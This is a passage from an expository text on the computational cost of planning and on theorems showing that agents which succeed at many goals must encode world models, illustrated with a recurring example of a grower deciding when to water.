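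To use pessimism, a planner needs an estimate of its own uncertainty. A common way to get one is to train an ensemble, a set of models that start from different random settings or are trained on different samples of the data. Where the models disagree, at least one is wrong, so the planner can penalise plans on which their predictions differ. It can also average the predictions. If five models had independent errors, averaging would cut the noise by a factor of √5, and the best of 1,000 useless options would look worth about 1.4 instead of 3.2. Training five models takes about five times as much compute as training one, and their errors are never fully independent, because their training data comes from the same records.

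Ha and Schmidhuber's simpler remedy was to make their model's predictions more random. This left controllers fewer reliable tricks to exploit, but too much randomness made the learned game too hard for them to learn anything.

None of these remedies can supply a variable missing from the data. Five models trained on the old owner's notebook without the weather would all make the same mistake about watering, and a planner that took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would leave the field dry.

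## Proofs about the cost of searching for a plan

The guarantees for learned models assume that the planner can find a nearly best policy in its model. That can be impossible in practice, even if the model is perfect and the objective is clear, because there are too many plans to compare. A planner that can take any of ten actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ action sequences to choose from. A computer that scored a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years to score them all.

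### Dynamic programming

Many of those sequences pass through the same states. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, which works out the best continuation from each state once and reuses the answer for every sequence that reaches that state.

Let V_h(s) be the highest total reward the planner can get from state s with h steps left. With no steps left, V₀(s) = 0. If each action a leads to one known next state s′, then

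V_h(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of r(s, a) + V_{h−1}(s′)

The planner computes V₁ for every state, uses those values to compute V₂, and so on. With 1,000 states, ten actions and 20 steps, this takes 1,000 × 10 × 20 = 200,000 evaluations. If the planner records the best action each time, it also produces a complete policy. When actions have uncertain results, the planner replaces V_{h−1}(s′) with its average over the possible next states. There may be as many as 1,000 of these, so the work can rise to 200 million multiplications, which a laptop can do quickly.

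The grower with a tank that held one watering was already using this method for two seasons. With a full tank, she could expect 1.55 good harvests if the present season was wet and 1.1 if it was dry, which averages 1.325 before she sees the weather. An empty tank gives 0.5 a season. With three seasons left and a full tank, her options are:

- wet season: using the water gives 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9, and saving it gives 0.8 + 1.325 = 2.125
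- dry season: using the water gives 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6, and saving it gives 0.2 + 1.325 = 1.525

So she saves the water if it's wet and uses it if it's dry, for an average of 1.8625. She can do the same for four seasons, and so on up to ten. Each season takes six sums, so she needs 60, although there are 2²⁰ (about a million) policies. The best policy is to use the water in the first dry season, or in the last season if every season is wet.

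### Objectives that add up

The recursion keeps no record of how the planner reached a state. This is safe when utility is a sum of rewards, because the rewards already collected don't change which continuation is best.

Suppose a driver wants the shortest route that visits each of 20 customers once. The length of a route is the sum of the distances between stops, but she can't tell from her current location which customers are left. The state must therefore include both her location and the set of customers she has already visited, which makes about 21 million states. Dynamic programming then takes roughly 200 million evaluations, far fewer than the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, but the number of states more than doubles with each extra customer.

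In the worst case, utility depends on the whole history in an arbitrary way. Each state must then be a full history, so there are as many states as histories, and dynamic programming is no faster than checking every history. If the planner can only look up each history's score, no other method will do better, since any history it skips could be the best one.

There can be too many states even when utility adds up. Thirty yes-or-no variables have 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. Liberatore (2004) points out that a list of all states always grows exponentially with the number of variables, so people describe large problems by how each action changes the variables and how the variables determine the reward.

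A compact utility function can make the search much easier. Suppose the grower has 30 fields in a row and must decide which to water. If her utility could be any function of the 30 choices, she would need a table of about a billion numbers and would have to read all of it to find the highest. But suppose the choices interact only because neighbouring fields share a pipe, so that her utility is a sum of 29 terms, one for each pair of neighbours. Each term has four possible values, so she can write down the whole function with 116 numbers.

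She can find the best choice by working along the row. At each field she keeps two totals, the highest so far if she waters that field and the highest if she doesn't. Adding the next field takes four sums, so the whole row takes 116. This is dynamic programming over fields instead of seasons. A utility function that splits into small terms in this way is called factored.

The saving depends on both the size of the terms and how they overlap. If pipes linked fields all over the farm, she would have to keep totals for combinations of many fields, and each extra field would double the number of totals.

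### Easy to check, hard to achieve

For example, a planner might have to light all 1,200 lamps on a panel with 300 switches. Each lamp is wired to three switches and lights up unless all three are in the wrong position for that lamp. A planner with the wiring diagram has a perfect model. It can check any setting of the panel by looking at three switch positions per lamp, or 3,600 in total, but there are 2³⁰⁰ settings, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

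This is a version of the satisfiability problem in logic. Each switch is a statement that can be true or false, each lamp is a condition such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether any assignment of true and false meets all the conditions. Satisfiability belongs to the class NP. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) describes NP as the problems a computer could solve by guessing an answer and checking it in polynomial time. Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

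Satisfiability is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, though most computer scientists expect that none does. So, as far as anyone knows, a planner's task can be infeasible in the worst case even when its utility function is a short sum of terms that are quick to compute.

The worst case may be rare. Programs routinely solve formulas from engineering problems with many thousands of variables, because those formulas have a structure the programs can exploit. If a formula is hard to solve, the goal of satisfying it falls outside the orthogonality thesis, as the hash-of-the-universe goal does.

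### Planning with a list of facts

The switches can be set in any order, but the order of steps matters in most plans. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) studies a simple kind of planning in which a state is a list of facts, each true or false. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can take it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. Nothing is random or hidden from the planner.

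Bylander proved that even deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists think PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, but nobody has proved this.

Planning is harder than satisfiability partly because plans can be extremely long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving 30 discs from one peg to another takes 1,073,741,823 moves, although the rules and the goal fit in a few lines. Checking a guessed plan of that length step by step would take exponential time.

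A planner can still manage with little memory, though the search takes an enormous amount of time. To find out whether it can get from one state to another in N steps, it tries each possible halfway state in turn and checks both halves the same way. Thirty true-or-false facts allow about a billion states, and a plan never has to visit a state twice, so no plan needs more than about a billion steps. After 30 rounds of halving, each check covers a single step, so the planner never has to remember more than about 30 halfway states at once.

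Bylander proved that planning is as hard as any other problem in PSPACE by showing that actions can simulate a computer with limited memory. The facts describe the contents of the computer's memory, and each action carries out one step of its program. Any question that such a computer could answer can then be restated as a question about whether a plan exists.

Planning can remain hard even when the actions are simple. The problem is still PSPACE-complete if each action has only two preconditions and two effects. If actions can make facts true but never false, a plan needs at most one step per fact, which makes the problem NP-complete. It is still hard because making one fact true can block an action that needs it to be false. With one precondition and one effect per action, the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP. According to Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026),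 in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, nobody yet knows whether it is harder than the NP-complete problems.

Some restrictions make planning easy, such as allowing each action to change only one fact and to require only that certain facts be true. A slightly modified version of the blocks world, a standard test problem about stacking blocks, meets this restriction. The planner can put every block on the table and then build the stacks it wants from the bottom up.

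Finding the shortest plan can be hard even when finding some plan is trivial. Suppose the grower has 300 jobs to get done, and each contractor she could hire does a particular three of them. Hiring every contractor will get all the jobs done if any plan can. But Bylander proved that finding the shortest plan is NP-complete even when the actions, like these hires, have no preconditions and three postconditions each.

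These proofs apply to any planner that must handle all such problems, however it works. Bylander called the results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", meaning planning by a program that accepts problems from any field. He acknowledged that heuristic methods can solve most cases efficiently without solving all of them.

### Chance and hidden information

When actions have uncertain results, the problem is to decide whether any policy does at least as well as a given target. How hard this is depends on how the problem is described, how much the planner can see and how long its plans can be.

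| Description of the problem | Planner sees | Length of plan | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of states | Everything | Any | Polynomial time |
| List of states | Nothing | Limited | NP-complete |
| List of states | Part of the state | Limited | PSPACE-complete |
| Variables | Everything | Limited | PSPACE-complete |
| Variables | Everything | Any | EXP-complete |
| Either | Nothing, or part of the state | Any | Undecidable |

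The upper half of the table comes mainly from *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987). If all the states of a Markov decision process are listed and the planner always knows which one it is in, dynamic programming and related methods find the best policy in polynomial time. The paper also shows that using many processors can make this dramatically faster if the process is deterministic, but most likely can't if it involves chance. Polynomial time may still be too long, and Littman, Dean and Kaelbling argue in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that large problems need better practical algorithms even though they are efficiently solvable in theory.

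The results for variables look worse partly because they measure the work against a much shorter description. A page of rules about 30 variables can replace a list of a billion states, so a method that takes polynomial time in the length of the list may take exponential time in the length of the page. Littman (1997) proved in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* that planning from such a description is EXP-complete, or PSPACE-complete if plans can take only a polynomial number of steps. EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method solves the hardest problems in EXP, but have only conjectured this for NP and PSPACE.

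Just scoring a plan can take a lot of computation when its results depend on chance. Littman and colleagues describe a child building a sandcastle. Digging a moat works half the time, and building the castle works half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without one. The plan "dig, then build" succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. The plan "build, then build again if necessary" does better, with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.4375.

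These sums are short because there are only two variables. With many variables, deciding whether a fixed plan succeeds more often than a given threshold is complete for PP, a class of problems that involve a kind of counting over all the random outcomes and that is at least as hard as NP. A planner can usually avoid this computation by accepting an estimate. If it simulates the plan 10,000 times, the share of successes will usually be within one percentage point of the true probability. A utility function that is quick to compute for one outcome is therefore enough for a planner that can tolerate small errors.

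Hidden information makes policies much larger. A planner that can't see the whole state may need to remember what it has observed, so its policy has to give an action for every sequence of observations. With two possible observations at each step, there are more than a million possible sequences after 20 steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis add that even with unlimited time to prepare, a planner most likely couldn't store the best policy in a form that would let it act quickly later.

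Searching only for policies short enough to write down makes the problem easier, but it is still hard. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, this restricted problem is like NP, except that checking each guess requires a PP calculation. If plans can be of any length, no program can always determine whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability, or even reliably distinguish problems in which some plan almost always works from problems in which every plan almost always fails. But if later rewards are discounted, the planner can stop at a finite horizon, and the loss can be made as small as desired by choosing a long enough one.

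### Sampling the future

Dynamic programming doesn't work when there are too many states to list. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) gives an algorithm that chooses an action only for the planner's current state. The planner needs a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state.

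For each of k actions, the planner samples C next states from the simulator. It repeats this from each sampled state until it has looked H steps ahead. Then it works back to the present, averaging over the samples for each action and choosing the best action at each state. It takes the best action from the current state, observes the next state, and plans again from there.

This takes time on the order of (kC)^H, regardless of the number of states. The sample may be far too small to estimate the probability of each next state, but the planner needs only the average value of the next states. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 people is about as informative in a large country as in a small one.

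Looking further ahead takes much more computation. With two actions and five samples of each, a search five steps deep requests about 100,000 next states, and a search ten steps deep requests about 10 billion. The guarantee that Kearns and colleagues prove requires far more. Suppose there are two actions, rewards are between 0 and 1, and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that total reward can't exceed 10. To guarantee a result within 1 of the best, their formula gives a horizon of 79 steps and about 55 billion samples of each action, which makes the running time a number with more than 870 digits.

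The planner can save some time by sampling less at deeper levels, where mistakes matter less. One such scheme reduces the running time to its square root, which in this example still has more than 430 digits. The planner can also merge copies of the same state at the same depth, as in dynamic programming. This keeps the search small if the planner can reach only a few states.

No method with only a simulator can avoid a search that grows exponentially with the number of steps planned. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a path that forks at each of H steps and has a reward at just one of its 2^H endpoints. Nothing on the path indicates where the reward is, so the planner has to try a large share of the endpoints. With 30 forks, there are more than a billion. But a planner that could read the 30 correct turns would only have to follow them, so the same goal can be easy or hard depending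 on what the planner knows.

A planner can also restrict its search to a limited set of strategies. In *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng show that a finite amount of simulated experience can be enough to find a nearly best strategy in such a set, even when there are infinitely many states and the planner sees only part of each. The best strategy in the set may still be poor.

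### No free lunch

The broadest argument against a general search method is the "no free lunch" theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1995 that any two search methods do equally well on average across all possible objectives. A method that does better than random guessing on some objectives must therefore do worse on others.

Igel's *No Free Lunch Theorems* states the theorem's assumptions. There are finitely many options and possible scores, and every objective is equally likely. The search never tries an option twice, and its only information about the objective is the scores of the options it has tried. The theorem measures search effort by the number of options tried, which leaves out the computation used to choose them.

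A small case shows why it is true. With four options that each score 0 or 1, there are 16 possible objectives. Whichever option a search tries first, eight of these objectives match its score. Each remaining option scores 1 under four of those eight, so the first score gives no basis for choosing among them. However many options the search tries, their scores don't help predict the scores of the rest.

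The averages don't show how much search methods can differ when some objectives are more likely than others. Suppose the grower can choose among 1,000 amounts of water, and her yield rises steadily up to some best amount and then falls. She can test two neighbouring amounts in the middle and discard the half that can't contain the peak. By repeating this, she finds the best amount in about 20 tests. If the yields had no pattern, any method would need about 500 tests on average.

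Suppose each objective in a set is equally likely. A sharper version of the theorem shows that the equality then holds if and only if every way of shuffling an objective's scores among the options produces an objective in the set. The forking path meets this condition because the reward could be at any endpoint. The grower's yields don't, because most shuffles would destroy the single peak.

Few sets of objectives meet the condition. In the example with four options, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets qualify. *A No-Free-Lunch theorem for non-uniform distributions of target functions* (2004) shows that the share is negligible in general. We can't infer from this alone which sets occur in practice, but Igel thinks real problem classes are unlikely to qualify.

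For objectives with short descriptions, there is a more direct reason. Thirty yes-or-no variables have about a billion possible outcomes, so there are 2 to the power of about a billion ways to assign each outcome a score of 0 or 1. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of these objectives can be described in 1,000 bits or fewer. Shuffling the scores of one of them among the outcomes typically produces an objective that needs a longer description. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to compactly evaluable objectives as a class, except in special cases such as objectives that give every outcome the same score.

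A consequentialist planner also knows more than the theorem assumes, because it has a causal model and can examine its utility function. It can therefore rule out many options without trying them, but it still might not find a good plan in reasonable time. The planner with the panel of switches knew everything about its problem and still might face an infeasible search.

### When looking further ahead makes things worse

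A planner that can't search to the end of a problem has to stop somewhere and estimate how good the states there are. Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau found games in which searching deeper before making that estimate surprisingly leads to worse decisions.

Suppose two players take turns, with two moves available in each position. A position is a win for the player about to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position. Suppose also that each position where the search stops has a 62% chance of being a win, independently of the others. At 62%, the share of wins is the same at every level of the search. The program's quick judgement of a position is wrong 10% of the time.

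If the program judges a position directly, it is wrong 10% of the time. If it judges the positions one move ahead and works back, the error rate rises to about 12%. It reaches 21% with five moves of lookahead and 39% with ten. Calling every position a win would be wrong slightly less often than searching ten moves ahead.

The errors grow because the search selects extreme values. A position is lost only if both moves leave the opponent in a winning position, so misjudging either of the resulting positions makes a lost position look won. This resembles the optimizer's curse, in which the option that looks best is often one the planner has overestimated.

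The effect depends on the assumption that the values of neighbouring positions are unrelated. Nau also studied a game in which each move adds or subtracts a point and the final total decides the winner. In that game, good positions tend to lead to other good positions, and searching deeper improved play. Chess is more like this game, and a chess program's evaluations also become more reliable when a deeper search reaches positions in which one side is clearly winning.

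Discounting limits this problem for a single planner with an accurate model. If the planner's estimates at the end of the search are off by at most 1 and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, a full search 20 steps deep is off by at most 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. But if the model is faulty, prediction errors build up with each step, as in the simulation lemma, so a shorter horizon may be better.

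### What "tractable" has to mean

Yudkowsky measures a goal's difficulty by how hard it is to find actions that achieve it. More precisely, we can call a goal tractable if some feasible computation finds actions that achieve it well, given the model and a description of the goal.

"Well" has to mean within a preset margin of the best. If it meant only the best, the grower's 300 jobs might count as intractable, even though she could easily get them all done by hiring a few more contractors than necessary.

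The definition also has to concern the problems the planner will actually face. Planning with facts and actions is PSPACE-complete in general, but stacking blocks is easy. If a goal counted as intractable whenever someone could construct a hopeless case of it, the general claim would cover almost nothing.

Even with this definition, each tractable goal might have a good method without any single method working for all of them. In theory, one method can come close to working for all of them when success is easy to check. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a universal search that runs every possible program side by side, gives shorter programs more time, and checks their outputs. If any program can find a solution quickly, this search will find one too, but it will be slower by a factor that roughly doubles with each bit of that program's length. That factor is about 10³⁰ for a program of only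 100 bits, so a practical general-purpose planner has to start with a much better idea of which methods to try.

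## Proofs that success at many goals requires a model

An agent with an accurate causal model can do well at many goals if it has enough time and compute for the search. It is less obvious whether an agent that does well at many goals must have a model. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby gave a famous answer in their 1970 paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat.

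The theorem Conant and Ashby proved, known as the good regulator theorem, is much weaker than the claim in that title. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem's regulator has the goal of minimising entropy, that is, making the outcome as predictable as possible. Under several other strong assumptions, such a regulator must always respond to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby treat this fixed rule as a model of the system.

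But a fixed rule may contain no information about the system. Of the grower's four watering policies, always watering is the best as a regulator because it makes the harvest most predictable. It gives a good harvest 75% of the time, while the other policies bring the odds closer to even. Since she waters in both dry and wet seasons, nobody could learn anything about the weather from her policy, and she could follow it without checking the weather.

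### Goals made of subgoals

Richens and colleagues get a stronger result by requiring the agent to succeed at many goals. Their environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has finitely many states, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals. Each subgoal, such as "reach one of these states" or "take this action there", must be met now, at the next step, or eventually.

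A goal can also offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a broken machine, which takes a series of steps that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. A good robot compares its chance of completing the repair with its chance of finding an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest alternative.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. An agent with a failure rate of d for goals up to depth n achieves each of them with at least 1 − d times the best possible probability. For example, if the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 achieves it at least 60% of the time.

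### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose we want to find out how likely a good harvest is when the grower waters in a dry season, and we can only watch what she does. We give her an either-or goal:

- water this season, and then have at most *k* good harvests in the next ten dry seasons in which you water, or
- leave the field dry this season, and then have more than *k* good harvests in the next ten dry seasons in which you water.

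Her first action commits her to one alternative. After that she can't improve her odds, because each of the ten seasons gives a good harvest with probability 0.6 whatever she does in between. If *k* is 5, "more than five" has a probability of 0.63, so she leaves the field dry. If *k* is 6, "at most six" has a probability of 0.62, so she waters. Because she switches at six out of ten, we estimate the probability of a good harvest as 0.6.

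A less competent grower gives a rougher answer. With a failure rate of 0.5, she may choose either alternative if it is at least half as likely as the other. She could then switch at any number from five to seven, so our estimate would be between 0.5 and 0.7. Asking about more seasons narrows the range, because the share of good harvests tends to get closer to 0.6.

Each attempt takes two subgoals (get to a dry season and water, then see a particular result), and the first action is one more, so N attempts make a goal of depth 2N + 1. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

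|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

For P = 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Depth of goals (n) | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 2,001 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.05 |

An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must still encode an accurate model if it can do this for deep enough goals. For a perfect agent, the bound on the model's error is loose. The agent switches its choice at the median number of successes, which is within one of the average, so 25 attempts (depth 51) are enough to estimate the true probability to within 0.04.

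However, the procedure can miss rare events. Suppose an action has a 1-in-200 chance of causing a flood. In 100 attempts there will probably be no flood, so even a perfect agent prefers "no floods" to "at least one", and the procedure estimates the probability as zero. An agent can therefore be very good at goals of depth 201 without knowing that the flood is possible. As shown two sections earlier, a model with this gap is useless to a planner whose only goal is to bring about such an event.

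Planners work out a policy from a model and a goal. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning work out the goal from a model and a policy, and Richens and colleagues work out the model from a policy and goals. Because they choose the goals themselves, they avoid Jessica Taylor's problem that choices alone don't separate an agent's beliefs from its values.

This result also differs from the older theorems that fit a utility function and a set of beliefs to an agent's preferences. Those beliefs may be false, and we can sometimes fit them even to an agent that acts at random. Here the agent must succeed in the real environment, so the procedure recovers the environment's real probabilities. If we assume only that an agent succeeds by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes.

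### A test, and an exception for one-step goals

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, from 500 to 10,000 steps long, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. For agents trained on 500 steps, the average error was about 0.16 even with deep goals. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, it was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.031 with goals of depth 200, and deeper goals didn't reduce it further.

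The remaining error probably came from the agents' own imprecise knowledge of their environment. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and an estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

At every depth, these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked because they did well on average. But each agent had built a model from its records and used it to choose actions. The test therefore shows that the procedure can extract a model from an agent known to have one, but not that an agent trained in some other way would acquire one.

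Richens and colleagues prove that no such procedure can work for agents that pursue only one-step goals. Even if an agent makes the best choice for every one-step goal, its choices put no limits on any transition probability. If the grower waters whenever she wants a good harvest this season, the chance of one might be 0.6 with water and 0.2 without, or 0.9 and 0.8. It might even be 0.5 either way, since any choice is then best. An agent needs at most a ranking of its actions to choose well for one step.

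### Coping with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt had already proved a related theorem about agents that keep the same goal while their environment changes. Before the agent decides, someone intervenes on the environment, for example by fixing a variable, reversing its value, or choosing at random among several such changes. The agent knows what kind of intervention it was. If it makes the best decision after every such intervention, its decisions are enough to identify the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility.

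For example, suppose the grower can buy drought insurance, which costs 0.3 and pays 1 if the season is dry. Dry seasons normally have probability p, which we don't know. Now suppose cloud seeders make the season wet with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of a dry season is then (1 − q)p, and she should buy insurance only if this is above 0.3. If she stops buying when q reaches 0.4, then 0.6p = 0.3, so p must be 0.5.

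Interventions can also reveal which way a causal arrow points. If the grower's barometer always agrees with the weather, her records are consistent with either the weather moving the needle or the needle controlling the weather. Suppose someone fixes the needle at "wet" and tells her so. She should still buy insurance if the weather moves the needle, since half of all seasons are still dry, but not if the needle controls the weather, since the season will then be wet. If she chooses correctly after every such change, her choices reveal the arrow's direction.

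The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced ones in which one variable changes how much another varies but doesn't affect the expected utility of any decision. For agents with a small regret, the recovered model is approximate. Its errors are roughly proportional to the regret, and it may omit weak causal links.

Like their theorem about approximate causal models, this one doesn't cover decisions that affect the rest of the environment, such as watering. Yamin, Deka and colleagues report in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) that Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan removed this restriction in 2025 for agents that make a sequence of decisions.

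An agent needs more causal knowledge to cope with a changed environment than with a new goal. Suppose the air pressure and the barometer needle change together each day, and an agent's transition model gives the probability of each pair of values tomorrow. The agent can use this model to plan for any goal about pressure and needle positions without knowing which causes the other. But if someone jams the needle, the agent needs to know that the pressure won't follow it. The transition probabilities don't contain this information, because both causal directions fit them.

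They do contain some causal knowledge, since they specify what each action would lead to. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge an agent needs when only its goals change.

### Agents that act at random or can't see the state

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions.

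Randomness makes an agent's choices less informative. An agent that tosses a coin to answer every either-or question succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, but nothing can be learned from its answers. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5, and the bound on the error is looser for agents that randomise. With 100 attempts, a true probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.4, the largest possible error is about 0.12, compared with 0.065 for an agent that never randomises.

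The result for hidden states is stranger because it implies that an agent to which all states look the same must still encode the probabilities of moving between them. This is possible because the goals in the proof have no time limit. The agent needs knowledge only to choose its first action. After that, it can act at random and will eventually make all the attempts the goal requires, even though it can't tell when it has made them.

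Cifuentes points out that the result requires goals stated in terms of the hidden states. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent that always observed the same thing could be perfect without knowing any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false, because wandering at random would no longer be a good strategy.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The grower's goal of at most five good harvests in ten covers 638 different sequences of good and bad harvests. Cifuentes instead offers a choice between two sequences, such as eight good harvests in a row or five bad ones. If the chance of a good harvest is 0.6, the grower prefers eight good harvests to five bad ones because they are more likely (0.017 against 0.010), but prefers five bad ones to nine good ones, which are slightly less likely. From those two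 choices, one can infer that the chance of a good harvest is between about 0.58 and 0.60.

The drawback is that long runs almost never happen. An outcome with probability 0.8 occurs 100 times in a row about twice in 10 billion tries. An agent could be very bad at choosing between two such goals, and nobody would find out from its successes and failures. Richens and colleagues used such goals in their test, where they could calculate the agents' chances of success instead of waiting for the agents to succeed.

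### Success on average

Few agents have a low failure rate on every goal in a large family. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only a low average failure rate and treats each either-or goal as a bet.

Suppose one side of a bet wins 75% of the time and the other wins 25%. If an agent picks the worse side with probability w, it wins with probability 0.75 − 0.5w, so its failure rate is two thirds of w. A failure rate of 0.1 therefore means it picks the worse side 15% of the time. When a bet is nearly even, the agent can pick the worse side often without losing much, but these bets also matter least for the estimate.

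Nayebi averages these results over all the bets to get a limit on the recovered model's average error. Unlike the limit for agents that do well at every goal, this one doesn't shrink to zero as the goals get deeper. If the average failure rate is 2%, the limit stays above 0.02, because the agent could be completely wrong about a few transitions without raising its average failure rate much.

Nayebi also shows that the agent's choices can reveal the effects of interventions but not, in general, counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a good harvest in a dry season has probability 0.2 without watering and 0.6 with it, and the grower didn't water her field and the harvest failed. If watering never spoils a harvest that would have been good without it, the probability that watering would have saved this harvest is 0.5. If watering always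 spoils such harvests, the probability is 0.75. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so the best policy for every goal is also the same.

This gap does not affect how a consequentialist planner chooses its next action, because its decision rule uses only the effects of interventions. The gap would matter if the planner's utility function penalised harm, defined as making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.

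When the agent can't see the whole state, Nayebi asks for predictions about future observations instead of transition probabilities. A simple bet shows only whether an event's probability is above or below 50%, so to recover the probability itself, we offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries, at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, a perfect agent's choices give the probability to within five percentage points.

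### What an agent has to remember

A grower whose water tank has no gauge must remember whether she has already used the water. Nayebi proves a general version of this. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but a bet that wins 75% of the time after one wins 25% of the time after the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories has to choose the same way after both. Its average chance of winning is then at most two-thirds of the best possible. An agent with a low enough failure rate on such bets must therefore have different memories after the two histories.

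Yamin and colleagues study an agent that doesn't know which of several environments it is in. They suppose that every nearly optimal agent passes through a certain state, and that the best actions there differ between two of the environments. They prove that an agent can be nearly optimal in both only if its memory when it reaches that state depends on which environment it is in.

Recovering transition probabilities from the memory requires the further assumption that the memory contains enough information to predict how well each action would do on a set of one-step test goals. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, since these predictions are about the next state.

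Yamin and colleagues illustrate both results with a small game called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork, with one endpoint above it and one below. The agent knows which endpoint to reach. In some episodes the game swaps the "up" and "down" actions with no signal to the agent, so the agent has to try one and see which way it moves. After training, they fitted a decoder to predict the agent's next position from its memory and its action. They compared the decoder's error at the fork with the error from always guessing the most common next position.

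| Agent | Success rate | Decoder's error | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 28% | 28% |
| Sees a window of three recent steps | 88% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 75% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and actions | 78% | 28% | 48% |
| No memory, told whether the actions are swapped | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Recurrent network, told whether the actions are swapped | 78% | 0% | 52% |

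The agent without memory succeeded less than 50% of the time, though it could have reached 50% by always going the same way, because the contradictory results kept it from settling on one direction. A recurrent network is a neural network that carries information forward from one step to the next. The recurrent network that had information about the swap still succeeded only 78% of the time, so the other recurrent agents may have failed partly because they were hard to train, not only because they lacked information.

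When an agent first reached the fork, Yamin and colleagues couldn't tell from its memory whether the actions were swapped. After it had tried an arm and come back, they could tell at least 97% of the time for the agents with memory, but still only half the time for the one without. This fits the idea of the theorem but isn't quite an instance of it, because an agent that hasn't been told about the swap can't know about it on the first visit, and so can't be as close to optimal as the theorem requires.

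### What the theorems leave open

Richens and colleagues claim only that an agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Their proof would also apply to an agent that doesn't use it that way.

An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 possible transitions to estimate. An agent could store one number for each, the value of *k* at which it should switch from choosing "more than *k* times in 100" to choosing "at most *k* times". When given one of the either-or goals from the proof, it would look up the number, take the corresponding first action and then act at random. By Cifuentes's argument, its success rate on these goals would be the best possible. The agent would contain a model, because its 2,000 numbers are the transition probabilities rounded to about the nearest hundredth. But if we asked it to reach a particular state quickly, it would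 still act at random.

Success at all goals of depth *n* is much stronger evidence of planning than success at the few goals the proof needs. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no real agent could store an answer to each. An agent that succeeded at all of them would have to work out each answer when it received the goal. Searching a model is the obvious way to do that, though the theorems don't rule out others.

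The proofs also allow for agents that nobody designed to have a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that robots could behave intelligently by reacting to it without internal representations. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Their conclusion is right if it means that a sufficiently general agent always encodes a model. But programmers usually call a method model-free if it never builds an explicit model, and the theorem doesn't show that such methods must fail. If one of Brooks's robots succeeded at enough deep goals, its behaviour would encode a model, whether or not anyone could find a representation inside the robot.

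The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other also excludes many real situations. A grower who salts her field can't restore it and try again 99 more times. An agent in such an environment might do well by avoiding certain actions without knowing exactly what would happen if it took them. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

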